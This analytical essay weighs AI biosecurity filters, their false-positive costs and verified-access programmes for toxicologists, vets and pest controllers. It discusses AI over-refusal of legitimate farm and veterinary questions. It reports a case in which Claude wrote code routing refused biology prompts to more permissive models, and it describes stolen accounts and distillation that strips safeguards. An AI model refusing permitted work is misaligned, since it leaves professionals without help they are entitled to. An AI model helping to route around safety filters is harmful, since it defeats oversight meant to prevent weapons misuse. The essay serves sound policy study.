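A pathogen can also do more damage than a chemical weapon because it can spread from person to person. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Their top concern was biology that could cause a pandemic, not chemical attacks. Toxins are on the biological lists but, like chemicals, don't spread from person to person.

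Companies often assess biological and chemical risks together. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk in a single category covering biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. The possibility of a pandemic may justify such precaution, but it doesn't automatically justify being equally strict about a question on a fumigant.

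### One million requests

Suppose a filter screens one million requests, of which ten are malicious, and that it catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative because nobody outside the companies knows the true ones.

| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious requests | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 999,990 legitimate requests | About 5,000 | About 994,990 |

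The filter blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests to stop nine or ten malicious ones, or roughly 526 wrong blocks for each right one.

The filter can still be worth using despite this many wrong blocks. If each one wastes $10 worth of someone's time, the 5,000 cost about $50,000, and the filter pays for itself if each correct block prevents more than about $5,300 of expected harm. For an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage, a correct block would only have to reduce the chance of the attack by about one in 190,000. For a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a reduction of one in 190 million would be enough.

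But the same arithmetic can justify almost any filter. If this filter wrongly blocked half of all legitimate requests, the cost would be about $5 million, and each correct block would still need to reduce the chance of the trillion-dollar pandemic by only about one in 1.9 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a company that wants a stricter filter can always justify it by assuming a large enough disaster.

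A better comparison is between the extra misuse prevented and the extra legitimate work blocked when a filter is made stricter. If a tighter setting raised detection from 95% to 96% and false positives from 0.5% to 1.5%, it would catch an average of 0.1 more malicious requests per million and wrongly block about 10,000 more legitimate ones. That is 100,000 extra wrong blocks per extra catch, about 190 times the filter's average at the original setting. A filter can therefore be well worth having even if it is much too strict.

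A safeguard that detects 95% of malicious requests could stop more or less than 95% of weapons projects. If attempts are independent, someone who sends the same malicious request ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But a weapon requires many answers, and repeated blocks can lead the AI company to investigate the account.

### A rule for a single request

The same comparison gives a rule for deciding whether to block one request:

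*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the request would serve a malicious purpose, *H* is the harm that blocking it would prevent in that case, and *C* is the loss from blocking it if it is legitimate. The company should block the request when the left side is larger.

*H* is much smaller than the damage a successful attack would do. It is that damage multiplied by how far the block lowers the chance of an attack:

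*H* = (chance if the system answers − chance if it blocks) × damage

If the answer is printed on a product label, the two chances are almost equal and *H* is close to zero, however poisonous the product. Researchers try to measure the difference between the two chances with uplift studies. Physical barriers also reduce this difference, because a person who can't make a substance gains little from learning how.

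The table applies the rule to three kinds of request. All the amounts are invented.

| Request | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | (1 − *p*) × *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of this insecticide does the label allow on wheat? | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 | $0.0001 | $5 | Answer |
| What could have poisoned these cattle? | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0.01 | $500 | Answer |
| Design a new toxic molecule, from an unknown user | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $10,000 | About $2,000 | Block |
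| The same request, from a chemist with a confirmed employer | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 | About $2,000 | Answer |

The label question is easy to decide. Almost everyone who asks it wants to spray a crop lawfully, and an attacker would learn nothing that isn't on the container. Blocking the answer does little harm, because the farmer can read the label, but it prevents no misuse.

The case of the poisoned herd is just as clear, even though the conversation may name several dangerous poisons. The vet is working backwards from symptoms to a cause, which is of little use to an attacker. The cost of a block is the most uncertain part, since it could be high if more animals are eating the same feed and no specialist is available, or close to zero if the vet rings a laboratory. Documented cases in which a blocked AI request delayed treatment of a poisoned person or animal are hard to find,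 so the $500 is a guess. The decision doesn't depend on it, because even a cost of $1 would be 100 times the expected harm.

The toxic molecule request is hard to judge because all three terms are large. Drug-discovery software proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, which makes design look easy. But someone would still have to make and use a molecule to cause harm, so *H* could be far below $10 million. A request for something deadly to aphids and harmless to mammals would lower both *p* and *H*. The last two rows differ only in what the company knows about the user.

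The rule also explains why a company might block so much more once it has a fallback, since each block then costs less. Suppose the weaker model gives a legitimate chemist 90% of the value of the stronger one but gives an attacker only 10% of the help. In the toxic-molecule example, *C* falls from $2,000 to $200, while *H* only falls from $10 million to $9 million. The company should then block when *p* is above about one in 45,000, instead of about one in 5,000.

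This works only if the fallback helps honest users much more than attackers. If it gives both 40% of what they wanted, *C* and *H* fall by the same proportion and the threshold doesn't move. Anthropic's case 3 is a reason for doubt, since Opus 5 wrote the poxvirus application and also answers the biology questions blocked on Fable. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot assist a malicious user as much as Fable can. That is probably true, but the wider the gap between the two models, the more a legitimate toxicologist loses as well.

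### Open-weight models and the honest user's burden

Instead of using Claude or ChatGPT, an attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, many open-weight models seldom refused even the restricted questions. Strict filters might therefore burden only honest users, such as a vet who can't easily switch because their practice pays for one approved AI product.

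In Case 1, the platform serving the virologists began sending biology prompts to more permissive models. Its developers tested new versions to make sure that prompts Claude normally rejects went to other models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

However, a model that refuses very little may also be much less capable. *H* depends on the difference between Fable's answer and the best answer the attacker could get elsewhere. Blocking an explanation on Fable prevents nothing if an open-weight model explains it equally well, but if Fable can solve a problem that no open-weight model can, the filter protects against that use until one catches up. Case 2 is consistent with this, since the bird-flu researcher kept using weak Claude models for weeks and, in Anthropic's estimate, got mainly clerical help. The researcher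 may have used other companies' models at the same time, which Anthropic would not have seen.

The protection a block gives is temporary, and other companies can shorten it by copying the model. Anthropic reports that Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly collected large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models. Its research found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology even if few of the answers concern biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. A block that made sense for Fable 5 in June 2026 could be pointless a year later, so companies should review their blocks whenever a new open-weight model appears and drop any that withhold only what is available elsewhere.

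Effort also matters, because running a large model takes equipment and some skill, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people often failed to get correct advice even from the leading models of the time. A filter can therefore stop someone impulsive or poorly organised without stopping a determined group. In Case 1, for example, the platform's operator regained access within days of Anthropic's ban.

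A filter is also only one of several defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but stopping a state programme depends mostly on deterrence by governments. Yet most of Anthropic's five cases involve state-linked research, which filters are least able to stop. The best laboratory trial studied beginners, whom filters could stop more easily, and found no clear uplift.

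Filters can also alert a company to possible misuse, and open-weight models can't undermine this use as easily. The chikungunya case came to light because a classifier blocked a request and staff then investigated. Someone who uses only a downloaded model won't be detected this way, but people who try Claude first may be. However, a company doesn't have to refuse a request to detect misuse. It could answer a question about a fumigant and still review the account later if a worrying pattern appeared. An honest fumigator would then get the answer but lose some privacy.

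The open-weight objection is strongest for most questions from farmers, vets and pest controllers. These usually concern known products and diseases, and the answers are often in labels, manuals and textbooks as well as in open-weight models. The objection is weaker for a wheat breeder or vaccine developer who needs the newest model to plan an experiment, because an attacker might also get help from that model that is unavailable elsewhere.

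## Verified access programmes and whom they admit

Verified access programmes collect the outside evidence a company needs to tell a vaccine developer from an attacker who asks the same question. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for life scientists, but built them around research organisations, where few vets or pest controllers work.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is a typical verified access programme. It gives approved organisations wider use of OpenAI's general models for biology. For example, an animal-feed company might apply so that its toxicologist can ask about mould toxins.

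Someone authorised to represent the organisation fills in a form about it and its planned uses. OpenAI must be able to verify that person's identity, employer and authority to apply. Applicants for an early version of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's separate life-sciences model, also went through a government ID check and gave basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. Studying mould toxins in pig feed clearly fits a feed company's mission, but a plan to study human influenza would probably raise questions.

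The security terms are harder for a small firm to meet. The form covers channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The firm must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It also agrees to pay OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if anyone uses the firm's login details in breach of the terms, and the wording looks broad enough to include someone who stole them.

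If OpenAI approves the company, the toxicologist gets looser safeguards. Providers can loosen safeguards by raising a classifier's threshold, switching the classifier off, or offering a model with different refusal training. OpenAI can later, at its sole discretion, ask for more documents, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund.

Approval alone may not give a scientist access to GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation, and may then have to give each user permission. Until they do, the scientist has only the ordinary models and their filters.

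### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic developed its programme with the US government. In late August 2026, the company announced that it had enrolled the first participants, and in September it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Researchers can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

Approved users can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. An approved toxicologist would therefore have Anthropic's strongest public model for the work that Fable redirects to Opus 5. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos. Summarising a long toxicity study of perhaps 60,000 tokens in 1,500 tokens would cost about 54 cents, so the price is unlikely to keep many laboratories out.

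By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could be a problem for a laboratory that has promised its clients confidentiality. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption from data retention on Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no such exemption for life scientists.

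Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 page refers to biology research and the life sciences in general, without naming toxicology, farming or veterinary work. It does not set out access tiers for life scientists, the evidence they need or the uses that remain forbidden. The ban on weapons work presumably still applies in full, as it does in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Toxicologists have more reason than agronomists to hope for access, because Anthropic named toxicology in August as a field it wanted to open through verified access.

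Anthropic's discounted subscriptions for scientists are a separate offer and do not change the filters. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year. Applicants must be principal investigators (heads of research groups) or equivalent at accredited universities or nonprofit research institutes. Anthropic also said in August, three weeks after the filter rewrite, that researchers in both biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models, so the rewrite had evidently not given chemists access to other models.

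Anthropic has also been willing to consider exceptions for single projects. It told applicants to a rare-disease research grant programme, which was open for applications until 2 August 2026, that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. This approach could suit the wheat breeder, since Anthropic would have to assess only one breeding plan.

### OpenAI's programmes

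OpenAI has several routes, and approval for one does not carry over to the others.

| Route | What users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology work | Organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research | Organisations with a business agreement |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Versions of Rosalind based on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, for frontier biology | The same organisations, after further review |
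| Life Science Research Special Access Program | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Select institutions with service agreements |

Laboratories at US universities can also apply for GPT-Rosalind through a separate academic plan. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

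The approved uses under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research include biomedical research, clinical and public-health work, vaccine development, regulatory and quality-assurance work, and supervised scientific education. Agriculture, veterinary medicine, toxicology and pest control are not on the list. OpenAI introduces the list with "may include", so it could approve other uses.

GPT-Rosalind relies much more heavily on vetting. OpenAI calls trusted access the primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it released in June 2026. OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not block its answers in real time.

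OpenAI checks for misuse after the model responds, using automated classifiers, information about the account and sometimes specialist reviewers. It also considers whether the activity fits the customer's approved purpose, so an account approved for feed safety that began asking about human viruses could attract attention even if the model answered every question. Since the June description, OpenAI has added the Discovery tier with its own safeguards, so Discovery users may be blocked more often than that description suggests.

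These looser limits may account for much of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's appeal, because it was only slightly more capable than GPT-5.5. It scored 63.4% on OpenAI's test of life-science research tasks, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.5. It scored 53.3% against 44.1% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a similar test based on published procedures. The newer GPT-6 version may have a larger advantage.

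OpenAI's current terms do not allow customer-facing products to use GPT-Rosalind, so an approved veterinary software company could give access only to its own staff. Without this restriction, one company's approval could extend access to thousands of small practices that would never apply for it themselves.

### Four applicants

The table applies the published criteria to four professionals. These are estimates, and the companies could decide differently.

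| Applicant | Anthropic's life-science programme | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| University toxicologist | Likely eligible | Likely eligible through the university | Eligible to apply in the US; elsewhere, only if the university has a business agreement |
| Contract residue laboratory | Unclear | Possible | Possible, for internal work |
| Rural vet in sole practice | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
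| Licensed pest controller in a low-income country | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The university toxicologist is in the best position to gain access. For Trusted Access, the toxicologist would have to prove their identity and post, describe the research and have authority to apply on the university's behalf. For GPT-Rosalind, the head of a US laboratory can apply through the academic plan. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, the request goes through its administrator instead. Approval of one department does not cover the rest of the university. A toxicologist in Nairobi can't use the academic plan, and a doctoral student anywhere would need someone more senior to apply.

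A contract residue laboratory measures pesticides on food for paying clients. It is a registered business and probably has written procedures and some control over who can use its systems, which should help it pass the checks. Its work resembles the "regulatory, quality-assurance, and compliance work" on OpenAI's list. But OpenAI also requires a biology research purpose, and measuring a pesticide on lettuce is routine chemistry. Approval for GPT-Rosalind is also limited to internal work. OpenAI forbids giving clients access to the model but does not say whether a report written for a client counts as internal.

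The rural vet could show a passport and a business registration, and "clinical" work might include animals. But the vet doesn't do research, and the security terms assume an organisation with several employees. Someone who works alone can't divide sensitive duties with a colleague, and would achieve little by monitoring themselves for insider threats. The form asks applicants to tick the statements that apply, so OpenAI might accept an incomplete set, but a sole practitioner would have little reason to expect that.

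Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that usually takes less than five minutes and accepts physical government photo IDs from most countries, but not employee badges. The pest controller could therefore prove their identity quickly, but the check would give Anthropic no evidence of their trade. Neither company's life-science programme clearly covers a business that does no research.

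Vets and pest controllers lose less from being excluded than toxicologists would, because most of their questions concern known diseases and labelled products, which should need no special access. When a filter wrongly blocks such a question, the company should fix the filter. A vet should not have to prove their identity to learn how to send a blood sample to a laboratory. Exclusion does more damage when the rule itself covers the question, as it may when a vet asks Fable how a toxin causes the signs in a poisoned herd.

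### What cybersecurity offers individuals

Anthropic treats individuals in cybersecurity more generously. Its Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
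| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a government ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of their security work. The account must also meet technical requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Defense Access works with an ordinary paid subscription, so the researcher does not need a business contract.

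Small firms can also qualify for the next tier. A testing company without a recognised accreditation can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly and has at least two testers with suitable certificates. It must also provide a recent test report, contract or client reference with the confidential parts removed. Applicants who request a high tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower one while the review continues. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

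The programme also has a category for client work. If a firm's own staff use Claude and the client receives only a finished report that those staff have reviewed, Anthropic calls this a managed service and considers it separately. A similar category would suit the residue laboratory and perhaps a poison centre, whose staff take outside questions and check the answers before passing them on.

One possible reason for Anthropic to be stricter in biology is that a virus could keep spreading long after its release, whereas a software company can often repair a weakness after an attack. An organisation can also monitor its staff, while a lone researcher has no such oversight. But the concern about spread does not apply to poisons. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the cyber rules on the grounds that the same capabilities help defenders fix weaknesses and attackers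 exploit them. Toxicology has the same problem, so comparable tiers seem reasonable.

A toxicology version of Defense Access could let a verified individual ask how poisons damage organs, how antidotes work and how to interpret residues. Requests to design new toxins could remain limited to vetted organisations. The feed toxicologist would then get most of what they need, while someone who lied to get in would get explanations but no design help. The programme would not prevent every wrong block, since Anthropic warns that even approved security professionals may have permitted work refused.

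### Insiders and stolen accounts

Credentials show that someone is a scientist, but scientists can also misuse models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says that the users in all five misuse cases that Anthropic published were scientists. Some of them might well have passed a credential check.

The programmes therefore check more than qualifications. The scientists in those cases hid their locations, for example, and a request for business registration might have exposed them. Imperfect vetting can still be useful. Suppose 10,000 people want help designing toxic molecules and ten of them are malicious, the same one in 1,000 as in the earlier cost example. If vetting rejects nine of the ten and one in five of the legitimate applicants, it approves about 8,000 people, one of whom is malicious.

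In that earlier example, blocking a malicious request prevented $10 million of expected harm, and blocking a legitimate one cost about $2,000. If vetting leaves one malicious user in 8,000, the expected harm of answering is about $1,250 per request, which is less than the cost of blocking, so the company should answer. If vetting caught only five of the ten malicious users, the expected harm would be about $6,250, and the company should keep blocking. These figures are invented, but they show that ordinary vetting can be enough when the blocked work is valuable.

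Vetting also produces false positives. In this example, it rejects about 2,000 honest applicants, who remain subject to the strict filter. SecureBio scores dual-use refusals as correct, which assumes that verified researchers can get their answers elsewhere, but an honest toxicologist whose application is rejected cannot.

An attacker could also steal an approved account. On GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has no real-time blocking, a thief who avoided openly malicious requests might get a good deal of help before anyone noticed.

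Both companies try to limit this risk through their security terms. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme currently requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three or four days on average. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These measures are sensible, but they add work for a small practice with no IT staff.

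### Who decides, and who gets left out

So far, life-science access has favoured American institutions. When GPT-Rosalind launched in April 2026, it was available only to US business customers. OpenAI said at the time that it was working with organisations including Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. GPT-Rosalind opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but the academic plan is still limited to US universities.

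The reasons are partly practical, since a company can check a well-known university more easily than a two-person laboratory in a country whose business register is not online. Starting with a small group also lets the company find problems before many people have access. But the places where checking is hardest may also have the fewest specialists to consult instead of a model. A plant pathologist at a poorly funded station could gain more from a strong model than a drug company with hundreds of biologists. Anthropic's rules for small security firms show that it can accept evidence such as client references without abandoning checks.

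The programmes also give companies influence over who can do certain kinds of science. OpenAI can change its terms by posting a new version, and it can end access at its discretion. Applicants may have to describe unpublished research to a company whose models also do biology. OpenAI invites rejected GPT-Rosalind applicants to contact support if the next step is unclear, but it mentions no outside body that could overturn a decision.

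A company has to decide who may use a dangerous capability if nobody else does. Gounder argues that there are no legal guardrails against harmful use of these models and that Anthropic's blocks were voluntary. A government licence could give applicants clearer rules and a right of appeal, but the government might be slow or favour its own institutions.

The US government is already involved in access decisions. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in 2026, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Anthropic and the government jointly review every application for Specialized Access in cybersecurity. OpenAI has a separate route for selected government bodies working on biodefence and public health. None of these arrangements gives a foreign toxicologist a right to apply or a published standard to meet.

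The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has promoted "managed access" for AI tools used in biology. Under this approach, low-risk tools stay widely available, and riskier ones go only to users who have passed checks suited to the risk. For chatbots, this would mean no check for a question about a pesticide label, a light check for the mechanism of a toxin and a thorough check for designing a new toxin. The life-science programmes now check organisations thoroughly but have no light check that an individual vet or toxicologist could pass.

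## Farm-specific systems and professional licences as credentials

The access programmes mostly screen research organisations, so they leave out farm vets and pest controllers. Two alternatives might suit them better. An advice system built for farming can answer from official crop guidance, which reduces the need to judge how dangerous a question sounds. AI companies could also accept existing government licences as proof of a person's trade.

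### The controls in KrishokTech

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali-language advice system for farmers in Bangladesh. A language model drafts the answers, but separate checks, run before and after the model, determine what reaches the farmer.

| When | What the system looks for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | A high-risk chemical, a poisoning or a personal crisis | REFER: stops and gives the number of a farm call centre or the emergency services |
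| Before the search | A request for treatment that names no crop | ASK: asks which crop it is |
| During the search | A photo and a question about different crops | CONFIRM: withholds chemical advice until the farmer picks one |
| After the draft | A dose that the official guidance does not support | DROP: deletes that sentence and sends the rest |

Suppose a farmer writes that some leaves have yellow spots and asks what to spray. The system offers a list of crops and some non-chemical advice. If the farmer picks potato, it searches about 2,100 passages of government guidance and removes those that mention only other crops. If the model then drafts an answer with ten times the permitted dose, the last check deletes the dose.

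Given 200 questions from real farmers, the system stopped all 30 that named no crop and let the other 170 through. The dose check removed 114 of 118 wrong doses that the team had inserted into answers, and left all 38 correct answers unchanged. In a larger test, it caught all 76 overdoses but only 65% of the invented waiting periods between spraying and harvest.

The crop-matching results call for more caution. Without any controls, 146 of 400 difficult queries retrieved at least one passage about the wrong crop. Fixing the crop in advance reduced this to 121, and the filter reduced it to zero. But the filter and the test used the same list of crop names. When the team checked 30 of the results by hand, four contained crops missing from the list, such as carrots.

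There is less evidence on false positives. The first check flagged none of 15 harmless questions, so the true rate could be as high as 18%. It also flagged nine of the 200 real questions. One was a mistaken safety match, and the other eight were about subjects the system doesn't cover, including livestock, so a farmer who asks about a sick cow gets a phone number instead of an answer. One mistake in 200 is a good result, though the true rate could be slightly above 2%, and probably few of the questions sounded alarming.

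### Wrong doses and weapons

KrishokTech protects well-meaning farmers from false or illegal advice, while a weapons filter protects other people from a user who may intend harm and could use an accurate answer to cause it. KrishokTech's dose check lets through any number that the official guidance supports, so it would not stop someone who wants accurate information for a bad purpose.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana with a similar aim. The software checks each draft answer against registered pesticides, the crop's growth stage and dose limits, then sends it to a government farm adviser for approval. In 1,240 simulated cases, 94% of answers met every rule. The software also reuses answers that advisers have already approved, which covered about 60% of the cases. A filter on the model could not block those answers, because the software doesn't call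 the model for them.

These designs show how a system can avoid some refusals. If a worker asks how long a fumigated shed must stay closed but doesn't name the product, the system could ask for the name and then quote the label. This does not verify the user, since anyone can name a product. But it limits the answer to information already public on the label, so someone who lies gains almost nothing.

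This would not help the wheat breeder or the vaccine developer, whose questions have no answer on a label.

### Refusals and follow-up questions in KrishokChat

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) presents a dataset of 85,979 Bengali farm questions and answers. Its safety section has 3,216 records in which the model should refuse and 16,896 (84%) in which it should ask for a missing fact.

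The dataset ranks six facts by how much they help with a diagnosis: crop, symptom, how suddenly the problem appeared, severity, growth stage and chemicals already used. The model should ask for the highest-ranked missing fact. The paper defines each fact's score as the variance of a probability, which can't exceed 0.25, yet gives crop a score of 0.91. The scores must be on another scale, but asking about the crop first still seems sensible.

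Many of the refusals would be false positives for a vet or a poison centre. The 12 refusal categories include animal health and human poisoning, as well as loans and land disputes. In one example of a correct refusal, a farmer with a pest in the rice asks which pesticide to use, and the approved reply tells the farmer to have an extension officer identify the pest first. That is reasonable advice, but the model could have asked what the pest looked like.

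The best of five general models refused or asked a question when it should have in about 24% of 323 test cases. KrishokChat-4B, a small model the team trained on the farm answers, did so in one case. The paper suggests that training on questions that always have answers teaches a model to answer everything. If so, training a model on farm data to reduce wrong refusals might also weaken refusals worth keeping, perhaps including those about weapons, which the team did not test.

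Anyone can download KrishokChat-4B and use it without a company's filter. But without reference material, it gave the correct treatment for only about 36% of test questions, and for 9% it named a chemical or dose that the source did not support. A pest controller might be better off with a large model, even if it sometimes refuses.

### Written rules for a farm model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, propose five rules for a farm assistant based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Three concern pesticides and disease.

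| Subject | The model should | The model should not |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide use | Cite the label or official guidance, and mention local rules | Recommend a dose the label does not allow, or an unclear mixture |
| Disease diagnosis | Suggest possible causes and checks, and advise local confirmation | Give a definite diagnosis from text alone |
| Food safety | Answer cautiously and suggest a regulator or professional | Help anyone evade the rules |

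The rules mostly concern how to answer, so a model that followed them would seldom need to refuse a fumigator outright. But the paper is only a plan, and the team has not trained or tested a model.

### Weapons requests and alarming but harmless questions

None of these four projects reports testing requests about chemical or biological weapons. KrishokTech would refer a request to the call centre if the request named a chemical on the system's list, which includes pesticides such as paraquat. A request about a chemical warfare agent might not match the list. The search would then find no relevant crop guidance, and the outcome would depend mostly on the underlying model's safeguards. The closest test used 25 requests that KrishokTech's team labelled "indirect sabotage". The system caught all of them, but the team had written them itself.

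The projects also provide little evidence about harmless questions that sound alarming. KrishokChat could provide a useful test, because 7,437 of its treatment records name a chemical and questions about all of them should get an answer. The current scoring counts both refusals and vague answers as omissions. Counting refusals separately would give a false-positive rate for pesticide questions. The test set has 346 questions from 243 distinct items. If a model refused none of them, its true refusal rate would probably be below about 1.2%, assuming the 243 items are independent.

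A farm system that uses another company's model can't loosen that company's filter. If a developer connected KrishokTech to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's classifiers would check the crop guidance as well as the question. The guidance might make it clearer that the question is about farming, or it might add pesticide names that trigger a block.

### What the licences prove

In the United States, only certified applicators and people working under their direct supervision may use restricted pesticides. J. J. Keller's *Pesticide Applicator Certification*, a guide for businesses, puts the number of applicators at about one million. Vets need a state licence, and those who keep controlled drugs, such as pentobarbital for euthanasia, generally also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

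| Credential | What the holder has shown | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Private applicator, usually a farmer | Can read labels, handle pesticides safely and recognise poisoning | State, territory or tribe |
| Commercial applicator | Knows pesticide safety, first aid and the law, plus at least one type of work | State, territory or tribe |
| Veterinary licence | Has a recognised veterinary degree and has passed a national exam | State board |
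| DEA registration | Has state permission to handle controlled drugs | DEA |

These credentials differ in how much they prove. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Federal Certification Standards for Pesticide Applicators*, a farmer can qualify by attending a course. Commercial applicators must pass a written exam under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). EPA rules also require applicators to renew their certification at least every five years. DEA registration mainly establishes legal permission and involves no exam in pharmacology.

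Pesticide licences already limit holders to particular tasks. A general farm certificate does not cover every restricted product, as J. J. Keller's *Standards for certification of private applicators* (2022) explains. States can also issue "limited use" certificates for named pesticides, places and methods, under rules reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Subpart D Certification Plans*. An AI company that wanted to open only some topics to a licence holder could use the same divisions.

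The European Union's 2009 directive on sustainable pesticide use requires professional users to complete training and hold a certificate, and shops may sell professional products only to certificate holders. American farmers need a certificate only if they use restricted products, so a licence-based system would reach a larger share of farmers in Europe.

Companies can check many of these credentials online. Many American states let the public look up the licences of vets and pesticide applicators, though each state runs its own register. MedPro Systems' *Veterinarian, Vet Tech & Facility License Validation* advertises checks against a national veterinary database, which suggests that an AI company could buy the service. DEA registrations are harder for outsiders to check because the agency's lookup tool is meant for other registrants.

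### A fumigator's licence as a key

Suppose a fumigator with a commercial licence for treating grain stores adds the licence number to an AI account. The AI company checks the name, category and expiry date against the state register, and confirms the fumigator's identity separately. Whenever the filter later flags a request, a second classifier identifies its topic. If the licence covers that topic, the request goes through, but the ban on weapons work still applies.

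| Request | Does the licence open it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the re-entry instructions on this label | Yes | Applicators must understand labels |
| What residue limit applies to this wheat? | Yes | Lawful use of the product depends on it |
| A worker has inhaled the gas. What are the symptoms and first aid? | Yes | The exam covers both |
| Which drug and dose should a vet give a poisoned dog? | No | A veterinary licence would open it |
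| Design a new compound that is more toxic | No | Neither licence covers it |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the filter wrongly blocks ten of every 100 questions the fumigator asks, and that the licence covers nine of the ten. If the topic classifier recognises 90% of those nine, about eight go through and two remain blocked. A licence prevents a false positive only when the topic classifier recognises that the licence covers the question.

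The last row differs from the earlier cost example, in which a chemist with a confirmed employer could get help designing a toxic molecule, because a refusal costs the fumigator much less. The chemist lost about $2,000 if the company refused. A fumigator loses almost nothing, because fumigation never involves designing a compound, and being trusted to use a poison safely doesn't justify getting help to design one. Even if only one such request in 100,000 were malicious, the expected harm per request, at the earlier figure of $10 million, would be $100, far more than the fumigator would lose.

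### Proposals and analogies

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) contains the closest proposal. AI companies would sort sensitive content into categories and set a check for each. In its biology example, anyone could get basic knowledge, but users would need an identity check for gene-editing laboratory protocols and a biosafety certificate for details of viral surface proteins. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, so checking a million pesticide applicators would cost less than $2 million.

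Wybitul argues that this can help but not harm people who are wrongly refused, provided companies demand checks only for requests they would otherwise refuse. That condition may not last, because a way around a block, like a fallback, reduces the downside for a company of blocking more requests. People without the right certificate would then be worse off.

The paper also estimates that even a crude rule requiring checks for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Such a rule could still affect most of a livestock vet's questions about infectious disease. The paper does not discuss pesticide or veterinary licences, and nobody has tested the scheme.

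Other proposals rely on different evidence. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests checking a user's institution, identity, publications and project plans. It does not list professional licences, and it covers specialised biology software rather than chatbots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes vetting users and checking whether their later requests match their stated purpose, as OpenAI now does for GPT-Rosalind. In cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes letting authorised researchers use functions that a filter blocks for everyone else.

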